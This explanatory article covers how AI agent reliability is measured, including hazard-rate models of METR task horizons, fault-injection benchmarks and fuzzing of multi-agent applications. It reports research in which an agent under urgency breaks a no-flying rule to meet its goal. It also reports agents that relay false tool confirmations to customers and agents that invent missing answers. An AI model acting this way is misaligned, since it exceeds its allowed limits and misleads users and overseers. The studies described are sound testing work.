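A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so an agent's owner needs to know what length of task the agent can nearly always finish. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested a simple way to calculate this length. He assumed that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. This chance is the hazard rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant hazard rate fitted the original data about as well as METR's curve, with one parameter instead of two.

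A constant hazard makes success decay exponentially, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. If T is the 50% horizon, then

P(t) = 2^(−t ÷ T)

and the horizon at any other success rate p is

T × ln p ÷ ln 0.5

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, its 80% horizon is 8 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 2.6 hours. Its 90% horizon is 73 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 7 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so the same agent completes a quarter of 16-hour tasks.

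Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and the agent has to get all of them right. A good fit would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that could repair an early error would not fail the task because of it.

A constant hazard is unlike fatigue, in which the hazard rises with use. A metal bar with a constant hazard that survived a million cycles would be no more likely to break on the next cycle than a new bar.

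METR publishes thresholds without margins, since a margin also depends on the target reliability and the length of the tasks the agent will receive. Suppose a company gives the agent with the 8-hour horizon tasks that take people 30 minutes. At 50% reliability, the margin is the horizon divided by the task length, which is a factor of 16. If the hazard is constant, the factor falls to 2.4 at 90% reliability and 0.23 at 99%. The agent therefore has a wide margin if the company can tolerate failure on half the tasks, but is much too weak if it can tolerate failure on only 1%.

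Nobody has directly measured the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can finish 99% of the time. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If design errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

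Real work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automated checks. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would. An agent with an 8-hour horizon therefore can't be expected to succeed half the time at what an experienced employee does in a day.

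### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Later analysts tried curves in which the hazard can change. A common choice is the Weibull curve, which engineers also use for fatigue lives:

P(t) = exp(−(t ÷ s)^κ)

The constant s sets the time scale, and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ equals 1, rises with time if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Fergus Hamilton reported in January 2026 that κ was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The following month Ord changed his view, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

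Ord's original essay had already noted that humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would allow. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a half-life of 1.5 hours would leave only 0.4%. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate each time the length doubles, when the model squares it.)

The shape matters most to an owner who needs high reliability. All four curves below have a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

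| Curve | Horizon at 80% | Horizon at 99% | Success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.9 | 2.3 hours | 4.3 minutes | 27% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds | 35% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 2 hours | 4.8 minutes | 33% |

A falling hazard means more success on very long tasks and more failure on very short ones. Ruiqi Zhao, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows that the hazard can appear to fall even when it doesn't fall in any single task. The curve therefore isn't evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has understood a task.

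A hypothetical agent illustrates why. Half its tasks are easy, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. The hazard is constant within each kind. Averaged over the two, the agent succeeds on 58% of 4-hour tasks, 45% of 8-hour tasks and 39% of 12-hour tasks. Read as a single survival curve, these figures would imply that 42% of runs fail in the first four hours, 23% of the remaining runs fail in the next four, and 13% of those still remaining fail in the four after that. The hazard appears to fall because the agent fails most hard tasks early, so the longer tasks it completes are nearly all easy.

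Demographers have known for decades that the frailest members of a population die first, which makes the survivors as a group seem to age more slowly than any of them does. Ord raised the possibility of the same effect in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao formalizes this point by giving each task its own difficulty, Z, which multiplies the hazard. The chance of success on a task of length t is then exp(−Z × (t ÷ s)^k), where k is the shape within a task. For a METR curve with slope β, any k of at least β can produce the same curve, given a suitable spread of difficulties. So when β is below 1, the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Testing more tasks wouldn't show which is true, because all three can give the same success rate at every length.

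METR's data contain plenty of evidence of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on each task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

### What a second run adds

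Under certain assumptions, repeated runs of the same task can distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of tasks. Zhao compares the chance that two runs of a task both succeed (pass^2) with the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard is constant, these chances are equal, because two 8-hour runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one 16-hour run. If the hazard falls within a task, the second half of the long task is safer than the first, so the long run is more likely to succeed than both short runs are. If the hazard rises, the second half is riskier, and both short runs are more likely to succeed than the long run is.

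The hypothetical agent passes this check. Its chance of two successes on an 8-hour task is half of 0.841² plus half of 0.0625², or 36%. Its chance of one success on a 16-hour task is also 36%. The check therefore reveals the constant hazard, which was not visible in the single-run curve.

Zhao applied the method to METR's public records of individual runs, from both the original and enlarged suites. No model's 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard in any of the main analyses, and many intervals for the strongest models indicated a rising one. In an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, requiring four successes in a row made the 50% horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This is consistent with a rising hazard. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make the horizon four times shorter, and a rising hazard would shorten it by less.

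The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these counts suggest. Runs that METR launched together may have shared a fault in the test equipment, which would make their results agree too often and look like a rising hazard. So Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The five strongest models in the original data all still showed a rise, but in the enlarged suite only three of the five models with enough data did. When Zhao restricted the enlarged suite to tasks that METR had timed people doing, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten strongest models.

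The method also assumes that difficulty has the same spread at every task length, and that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls the second of these the prefix assumption. METR's data can't test it properly, because each task has a single length and the records show only whether the agent finished. If the early steps of long tasks are harder, success will fall more steeply with length, and the estimated hazard will rise.

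### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption on arithmetic. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b. At each step it multiplies the last result by the next number in list a, then adds the next number in list b. Every result lies between 0 and 9, so the numbers don't get larger as the chain grows. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. The model has to write out every result, so Zhao could see where the first error occurred.

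In a pilot, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 of these chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Its success on those 24 steps was lower in the longer version for 65 chains, higher for 17 and the same for 18. Later experiments with the same model on new chains repeated the result, with average drops of 9.5 to 14 percentage points. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, was accurate enough to need longer tasks of 48 and 96 steps, and its success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the 96-step version.

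In one of the Qwen experiments, extending the task past step 24 hardly affected the first 18 steps but raised the failure rate in steps 19 to 24 from 1.8% to 13.4%. These rates count only runs with no earlier error, so earlier wrong results can't explain the difference.

Most of Qwen's drop came from the length of the lists. Zhao asked Qwen for the first 24 results from lists of 48 numbers, and compared its score with the same request on lists of 24. The longer lists lowered its score by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Asking for all 48 results instead of 24 made little further difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for all 48 results also had a clear effect, though Zhao's comparison also changed one sentence of the instructions.

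The prefix assumption therefore failed in both models, which undermines reading METR's end-of-task results as a hazard that rises within a task. But Zhao also found a rise that doesn't depend on the assumption, by comparing two points in the same runs. If the second half of a task were no riskier than the first, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot it was lower than that square by about 50 percentage points on average, so for at least some chains the risk built up faster in the second half.

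### Fatigue or repeated chances to fail

The arithmetic results resemble fatigue in that the model became more likely to fail as it went on, even when it had made no visible mistake. The resemblance weakens when the work starts afresh, because a cracked bar stays cracked when its test is restarted. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the failure rate in each block of six steps returned to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about what it had been in a short task.

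The model's weights don't change during a task, but text accumulates, including the instructions, tool results and the model's own reasoning. A fresh start discards most of this text. Zhao's restart also shortened the lists, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fresh start or the shorter lists helped. Either way, the difficulty came from what the model had to read and keep track of.

An agent can do lasting damage to the project it works on. If it deletes a file in the first hour or builds on a faulty design, the error remains after a restart, and later work may depend on it. Because this damage persists, it is closer to a fatigue crack. Neither METR's scores nor Zhao's arithmetic measures it, since METR records only how each run ended and Zhao counted only first errors. Zhao's tasks also involved no tools, and the two models are far smaller than the ones at the top of METR's chart.

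Repeated chances to fail, on a mixture of easy and hard tasks, are enough to produce METR's curve without any kind of fatigue. The arithmetic is also good evidence that steps can become harder within a longer task. This is a reason to distrust predictions for long tasks made by multiplying success rates from short ones. Such predictions will be too optimistic if the steps get harder, and too pessimistic if the agent can catch and repair its mistakes.

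Developers could find out which applies to their own agents with little extra work. Zhao recommends recording whether each run is still correct at checkpoints fixed in advance, and running some tasks in a short and a long version that begin the same way. Restarting from a checkpoint would also test recovery, but someone has to verify the work up to that point first so that the new run doesn't start with the old run's errors.

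## Agents run with faulty tools at rising fault rates

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake and its tools more chances to fail, such as when a website times out, a database refuses a request, or a search returns half its results. Testers can cause such failures on purpose and increase the load, measured as the percentage of tool calls that fail. So far they have raised it only part of the way. The same percentage can be a light or a heavy load, depending on which faults the agent meets and whether it can detect them.

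### From failing servers to failing tools

Fault injection means deliberately making a component fail to see how the rest of the system responds. Engineers of dependable computers had formal methods for it by 1990. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. A tester who injects a fault can also repeat it under the same conditions.

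Chaos engineering, which grew out of work at Netflix, applies the method to systems that customers are using. Engineers state a hypothesis about what a service can withstand, inject a fault and see whether the hypothesis holds. Netflix's Chaos Monkey shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them automatically, according to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018).

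A chaos test normally shows whether a service keeps running. Testers of agents also want to know what the agent does when a tool fails. It may retry, switch to another tool, tell the user that the tool is down, or invent the missing answer.

### ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) is a graded test of this kind, with 20 tasks across scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent has to book a customer the cheapest flight from London to Paris. A program then checks the reservation records, so the agent can't pass just by saying it booked the flight.

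Gupta tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two kinds of surrounding program. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion also has the model review its failures. The test has three loads:

- Repetition (k) is the number of runs of the same task that must all succeed.
- Rewording (ε) is the extent to which the instructions differ from the original. At 0.1, the tester substitutes synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the requirements. At 0.2, the tester also adds irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases.
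- Fault intensity (λ) is roughly the share of tool calls that go wrong. At 0.2, the settings make 17.5% of calls time out, hit a limit on the number of requests, or return truncated, out-of-date or differently formatted data.

The success rate at each combination is R(k, ε, λ), which Gupta calls the reliability surface. The failure threshold is the point where this rate drops below the level the agent's owner requires.

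| Load | Levels tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1 and 2 runs | On travel tasks, 87.5% of single runs succeeded, and 75% of pairs |
| Rewording | 0, 0.1 and 0.2 | Gemini's success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% |
| Fault intensity | 0 and 0.2 | Success fell by 7.5 points with ReAct and 10 points with Reflexion |

The travel figures imply that every task that failed on one run succeeded on the other. The failures therefore look random, rather than like fixed weaknesses that users could learn to avoid.

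Gemini succeeded 84% of the time with rewording and faults both at 0.2. An owner who requires 90% would count that as a failure, but for one who requires only 50%, the result is censored because the test stopped before success fell that far. Two levels of fault intensity are also too few to show whether agents degrade gradually or break suddenly. Gupta defined a heavier level, at which 27.5% of calls fail, but did not run it.

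The fault results are also hard to reconcile. In a separate experiment at λ = 0.2, agents succeeded in 77 of 80 runs with mixed faults, so the faults can't have lowered the success rate by more than 3.75 points there. The larger falls could be right only if faults lowered it much more in the main experiment, which included reworded tasks. Gupta also concludes that request limits do the most harm, because agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with request limits alone and 79 of 80 with timeouts alone, but a difference of four runs could easily be chance.

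### How retries hide a threshold

An agent that retries can look almost unaffected by faults until their rate is high. Suppose a task needs five tool calls, the agent tries each one up to four times, and every attempt fails independently with probability λ. The agent gets through all five calls with probability

(1 − λ⁴)⁵

The agent's chance of completing a task is 99% when the fault rate λ is 20%, 72% when it is 50%, and 7% when it is 80%. A test that stopped at 20% would reveal almost no failures in an agent that fails most of its tasks at 70%.

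*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) separates temporary faults, for which each retry has a 50% chance of working, from persistent ones, such as a missing permission. Retrying doesn't help with a persistent fault, so the agent has to find another route or report that the information is unavailable. Two tests with the same fault rate can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

The effect of faults also depends on the task. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compares three fault levels. On a customer activation task, an ordinary agent's success rate fell from 92% at the low level to 64% at the high level. On an invoicing task, it fell only from 100% to 96%. Adding a wrapper that verifies tool calls kept the success rate on the activation task at 100% at all three levels.

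*Alpha* (2026) reports both gradual and sudden failure in a language model controlling a simulated robot arm. As the grip slipped more often, success fell from 60% to 40% and then 20%. When the fault put the target out of the arm's reach, success was zero even at the lowest intensity. Each level had only five runs, so the evenness of the gradual decline may be partly luck. A scripted controller slipped on exactly the same runs as the language model, so the gradual decline reflects the gripper's behavior rather than the agent's ability to cope.

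### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency has four metrics: whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take those actions in the same order, and cost about the same.
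- Robustness has three: how much accuracy survives tool faults, changes in data formats, and reworded instructions.
- Predictability has three: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two.
- Safety has two: how often the agent keeps within its rules, and how severe its violations are.

They calculate consistency of outcome by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task scores 0.36 on it, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum, because the metric is designed to measure consistency separately from competence.

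Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks, one with 26 airline customer-service tasks and the other with 165 questions that require tools such as web browsing and file handling. Accuracy rose steadily across model generations, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the questions. That score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones.

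Tool faults don't explain the slow progress. Most models scored close to the maximum on fault robustness, while rewording produced much larger differences between them. But the fault test was mild, because the test program repaired most faults before they reached the agent. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults into 20% of calls, and their published code then retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so only about 2.1% of calls finally return a fault to the agent.

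### Whether ordinary strain weakens rule-following

An agent with faulty tools may do worse work, or it may start breaking rules to get the work done. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) first put ordinary strain on agents that plan trips in a simulation. Jiang and Tang extended runs from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, or made the tools return temporary errors, partial results and inconsistent formatting.

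Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents satisfied. The drop was larger for explicit requirements, such as the budget and the type of cuisine, than for common-sense ones. Ordinary strain therefore makes agents follow instructions less reliably. But an itinerary that exceeds the budget is mainly poor work, and the pass rates don't show whether the agent lost track of the budget or knowingly ignored it.

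Jiang and Tang's main experiment put goals and rules in conflict. In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying every rail route, the agent reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and decided to book a flight. Without the urgency, it refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

When pressure rose from low to high, GPT-4o's pass rate on the rule checks fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while the share of tasks in which it reached the goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. This fits Jiang and Tang's explanation that breaking rules removes obstacles to success. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fit less well, because its success rate fell from 66.3% to 58.5% even though its compliance fell further than GPT-4o's, from 69.2% to 46.8%.

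These figures can't give a failure threshold, because the pressure had only two levels and no unit. They also come from tasks designed to make a rule conflict with the goal, some of which had no permitted solution. A broken tool probably creates the same conflict only when it removes the last permitted way to complete the task. Testers could check this by disabling the permitted methods one at a time and recording when the agent first breaks a rule.

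### When an injected fault is evidence

A tester can draw the wrong conclusion even from a clear failure under an injected fault. Suppose an agent tries to change a customer's flight, and the tool reports success although the reservation hasn't changed. The agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed. It has passed on a false result, but it has ignored contrary evidence only if it had already chosen to check the reservation and seen that it was unchanged.

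*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 1,191 runs of five models with four kinds of fault. Its main analysis included 141 runs with a false confirmation like this one, and agents relied on the confirmation in 101 of them. Agents had seen the contradicting record beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

All 101 are failures for the customer, but the distinction matters to a developer repairing the agent, because an agent that never checks needs a different remedy from one that checks and ignores the result. Removing a cue to re-read the reservation raised reliance on the false confirmation from 76 of 115 runs to all 115, so prompting is a promising remedy for agents that never check.

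A different fault gives stronger evidence of the second problem. He and colleagues changed the date of a return flight to one before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, yet agents used the impossible return date in all 149 runs.

When agents saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the false confirmation, they had dropped the claim by the end in 26 of 27 runs, but this correction doesn't undo anything the customer did in the meantime. Automatic review of the transcripts was also unreliable. One of the better methods found the exact step at which the agent first relied on the fault in only 45 of 88 runs, and it wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where there was none.

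An agent can avoid the fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), which covers tools connected through a common standard called MCP, describes an agent that converted units from memory instead of calling the faulty tool. It scored well on the task, but its score doesn't show how it handles faults. Testers therefore need to report how many runs encountered the fault.

These tests also need runs without faults for comparison. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), repeating a task without any faults led to the same final state in only 63.3% of cases. A missing tool lowered recovery clearly below that figure, to 39.9%, but the effects of the other faults were no larger than the normal variation between runs. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials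 where nothing was wrong. A fault rate counts an explicit error and a wrong value as one failed call each, although the wrong value is harder to detect.

### Why a safe retry is not a recovery

Some faults leave even a careful agent unsure whether an action succeeded. If it sends a ticket update to a support system and gets no reply, the update may or may not have gone through, so a retry could apply it twice. The usual safeguard is to make the action idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The program around the model attaches the same identifier to each attempt, and the support system ignores any request whose identifier it has already handled.

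Xu (2026) tested this safeguard in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* by interrupting actions in ten ways, with 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems. Simpler programs repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, while the full program did so in none.

Xu then turned off reconciliation, the step in which the program checks the support system's records after a crash. The program still didn't repeat any actions, but in all 100 trials where it crashed just after an action took effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could do so every time. Both versions would have had perfect scores on a test that counted only repeated actions.

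The protection slowed the full program to about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When faults stopped the full program from saving its own records, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. Xu replayed recorded model responses, so the study measures the surrounding program and not a model's judgement. It also doesn't estimate how often such crashes happen in real use.

### The missing service load

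An owner needs to know the fault rates that the agent will meet to turn a fault curve into a margin. The few available figures suggest that ordinary rates are low. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks without injected faults, 4 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,170 tool calls failed, or 0.34%. A test's 20% fault rate would be nearly 60 times higher. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) finds similar rates of tool errors in Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful and failed tasks, which suggests that something other than faulty tools caused the failures.

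Average fault rates can be misleading because faults cluster. Suppose a tool is down 1% of the time and works perfectly otherwise, so its average fault rate is 1%. If the failures were independent, three attempts in a row would all fail one time in a million, but because they come in outages, three quick attempts all fail about one time in a hundred.

Owners would therefore need the rate of each kind of fault for each tool, the length of outages, and the share of tasks that depend on the tool. Error logs give only part of this. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a vendor that returned the same error code for too many requests as for an invalid request, so the testers had to repeat each rejected request to tell the two apart. Wrong or incomplete answers may not appear in error logs, so someone has to compare a sample of the tool's answers with the correct data. This need not cost much, since the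 whole SilentProbe study cost less than $8.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents have no fixed distribution of demands from which to calculate a classical failure rate. This objection is strong for an agent that can visit any website but weaker for one that uses the same five company systems every day, because its owner can measure how often those systems fail.

Suppose such an owner finds that 4% of calls fail at random in the worst hour expected in a year. A test carried far enough shows that the agent's success drops below the required level when 9% of calls fail. If the owner requires a factor of safety of 1.5, the margin is

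9 ÷ (1.5 × 4) − 1 = +0.5

This margin applies only to random faults of the kinds tested. A complete outage needs a separate test with a different failure criterion, since no agent can finish a task that depends on a tool that is down. In that test, an agent passes if it stops and reports the outage, without inventing a result or breaking a rule to get around it.

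## Fuzzing programs and fuzzing agents

A tester who injects faults has to think of each kind of fault first. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the software on them, and records the ones that make it fail. Programmers have used the method since around 1990, and in 2026 several groups applied it to agents. They found many faults, although an agent's failures are seldom as obvious as a program crash.

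### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing began with Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1988 he was using a Unix computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line added stray characters to his commands. To his surprise, these characters crashed everyday programs. Miller and his colleagues then fed random characters to almost 90 standard programs on seven versions of Unix. In their 1990 study, between a quarter and a third of the programs on each version crashed or hung.

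Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input. An image viewer may reject any file that doesn't begin with a fixed four-byte signature, which four random bytes match about once in 4.3 billion tries. Later fuzzers get past such checks by measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, made this approach popular. It works in a loop:

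1. Seed. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, such as small image files.
2. Mutate. The fuzzer picks one and changes it, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a block.
3. Run. The program processes the changed input while added code records which branches it takes.
4. Keep. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of inputs to mutate.
5. Record. If the program crashed or hung, the fuzzer saves the input for a programmer to examine. Then it returns to step 2.

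If an image viewer checks a file's four-byte signature one byte at a time, each correct byte makes the viewer run new code. The fuzzer keeps that byte and works on the next, so it needs four searches of about 256 tries each instead of one search of about 4.3 billion.

Fuzzing produces a collection of failing inputs but no failure threshold. A tensile test finds a threshold by increasing the load until the specimen breaks, but corrupt files have no comparable scale to increase along.

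Step 5 can run unattended because a crash is an unambiguous oracle. Nobody has to know the correct output to see that the program shouldn't have crashed. This makes very large campaigns possible. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) describes a Google service that was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source projects.

A viewer that displays every photograph upside down would pass all of those tests. The oracle problem is how to decide whether an output is right for inputs that nobody has examined. Programmers can extend the crash oracle with tools that detect hidden memory errors, but some failures cause neither a crash nor a memory error, so a fuzzer may trigger them without detecting them. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives the example of an attack in which a user gains privileges that the system should have refused.

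### Testing as species discovery

Böhme once met a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain. The security researcher in charge of each test decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

Aircraft engineers can extrapolate from a few tested loads because a structure responds gradually to changes in load. John Rushby pointed out in 1992 that software has no such continuity. Changing one character of the input can make a program follow a different path, so a correct result for one input is little evidence that the program will handle similar inputs correctly.

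Böhme's answer comes from ecology. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from about half a hectare of rainforest, and found 6,144 species. Such a survey always misses some rare species, and ecologists use the number of species caught only once or twice to estimate how much it missed. In Böhme's analogy, each test input is an animal and the behaviour it causes is its species. A behaviour can be a path through the code, a kind of crash or anything else the tester can distinguish.

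Suppose n inputs each show one behaviour, and f1 behaviours appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is then

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f1 ÷ n

This is because, if one of the n inputs, chosen at random, had come last, its behaviour would have been new only if no other input showed it. This is true of f1 of them.

If exactly five behaviours appear only once in 100,000 inputs, the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000. If none of the inputs caused a crash, a crash would be a new behaviour, so the estimated chance that the next input causes one is also at most 0.00005. That is small for a single input, but a fuzzer that runs 1,000 inputs a second would still find something new about every 20 seconds.

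The number of behaviours seen exactly twice, f2, helps to estimate how many remain unseen. A standard estimate is f1² ÷ (2 × f2), so if the example had two such behaviours, about 25 ÷ 4, or roughly six, would remain unseen. By Böhme's extrapolation, another 100,000 inputs would reveal three or four of them and lower the chance of a new behaviour to about 0.000022. A tester can then decide whether that gain justifies running the fuzzer for longer.

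### Limits of the estimate

The figure of 0.00005 applies to the fuzzer's next input. Users don't flip random bits, and a fault that the fuzzer almost never reaches may lie on a path that they take every day. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to users in a trial release. It counts each user's encounter with a defect as one draw, so f1 ÷ n estimates the chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect. This requires records of how many users encountered each defect, which an ordinary list of bug reports doesn't contain.

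The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 encounters, the mean estimate was 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But the estimate was too low in 43% of individual samples, and a developer who relied on it as a bound in those cases would have been too optimistic. The estimate also applies only to the version that users tried. Fixing a defect on the sign-in screen, for example, can expose users to defects beyond that screen that nobody could have met before.

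Guided fuzzers cause a different problem. The argument for the formula assumes that any of the inputs could equally well have come last, but a guided fuzzer chooses each input based partly on the results of earlier ones, so the order matters. Böhme tested the estimates anyway by running AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging evidence that the estimates work for AFL on similar programs, though Böhme describes the study as preliminary.

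### What replaces code coverage

An agent that books the wrong flight finishes without crashing and reports success. Code coverage also reveals little about the agent's behaviour, because most of it depends on a model and written instructions. In *FLARE*, Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the fuzzer they had built, also called FLARE, and three others on 16 small open-source applications in which several agents work together. In one application, two agents play chess. All four fuzzers ran every line of its code, but only FLARE produced a game in which the agents took turns as intended.

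FLARE replaces code coverage with two other measures. Intra-agent coverage is the share of each agent's possible behaviours that appear in the tests, including bad ones such as falling silent. Inter-agent coverage is the share of the permitted orders of agent actions that appear in the tests. One of the applications makes short videos with a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. It has one permitted order if the application fixes the sequence, and two if the voice actor and the designer can swap places.

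A language model works out these lists from the application's source code and instructions. It also writes specifications of what each agent should do, which serve as the oracle. Human reviewers judged 61 of their 64 parts correct. After the tests, one model-driven agent compares the records with the specifications, and another reviews the violations the first reports.

| | FLARE | Best of three other fuzzers |
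|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent coverage | 96.9% | 87.4% |
| Intra-agent coverage | About 91% | 90.1% |
| Crashes found | 5 | 6 |
| Other failures found | 56 | 0 |

In one failure, an agent told to analyse property listings in Rome analysed listings in Milan instead. In the video application, a setting prevented any agent from acting twice in a row, so the director agent made the video but could never end the job. A developer can fix faults like these once someone points them out.

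The comparison of 56 failures with none is weak evidence of how well FLARE searches, because the other three fuzzers could detect only crashes. They would have missed the Milan report even if they had caused it. A fairer test would also apply FLARE's oracle to their runs. On crashes, which all four could detect, FLARE did no better than the best of the other three.

FLARE also leaves the user's request unchanged when it mutates a test, because a different request would have a different correct answer and the specification would no longer apply. FLARE instead varies the order of the agents where the application allows it, the model behind an agent, and the randomness of the model's output. A failure found after changing the model may not occur in the application that people use.

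The coverage figures also depend on the model inside FLARE. When Hui and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro, the number of failures other than crashes rose from 56 to 67, while intra-agent coverage fell from 91.4% to 81.6%. The two percentages have different denominators because the model determines which behaviours count as possible, whereas testers measuring code coverage can agree on how many lines a program has.

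### Failures that don't always repeat

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for security faults that arise when an agent passes data from one tool to the next. For example, an agent fixing a bug may search the web for a patch, download it, save it and run it. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they let an unknown website run code on the user's computer. ChainFuzzer tested 20 popular open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of them. Of these, 302 required more than one tool, so testing the tools one at a time would have missed them.

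Wu and colleagues' oracle is the observed effect of a tool call, such as whether a command ran. This is nearly as clear as a crash, and much clearer than a model's opinion of whether an agent followed its instructions. It works because they restricted the search to a few kinds of harm that leave visible evidence.

ChainFuzzer compares its full system with versions that lack one step, but not with any outside method. The system found 63 vulnerabilities without the step that identifies risky combinations of tools, 96 without the step that repairs unreliable prompts, and 132 without the step that varies the test inputs. Each step clearly contributes, but these figures don't show whether another fuzzer would have found more.

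The repair step was necessary because an agent given the same prompt doesn't always use the same sequence of tools. Prompts written to produce a certain sequence succeeded in 27% of runs before repair and 95% after. Wu and colleagues accepted a prompt only if it worked five times in a row, which is the pass^5 standard applied to the tester's own input. Repair raised the share of prompts that met this standard from 9.5% to 92.5%.

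This rule gives developers failures they can reproduce, but it leaves out intermittent ones. A prompt that triggers the sequence half the time has only a 3% chance of triggering it five times in a row. In a service with thousands of users, that sequence would still occur often.

Intermittent failures also make repairs hard to check. Suppose an agent fails a task in 10% of runs. A developer changes its instructions, and the next five runs all succeed. That would happen 59% of the time even if the change had done nothing. With an ordinary program, by contrast, a saved input that no longer causes a crash is usually good evidence of a repair.

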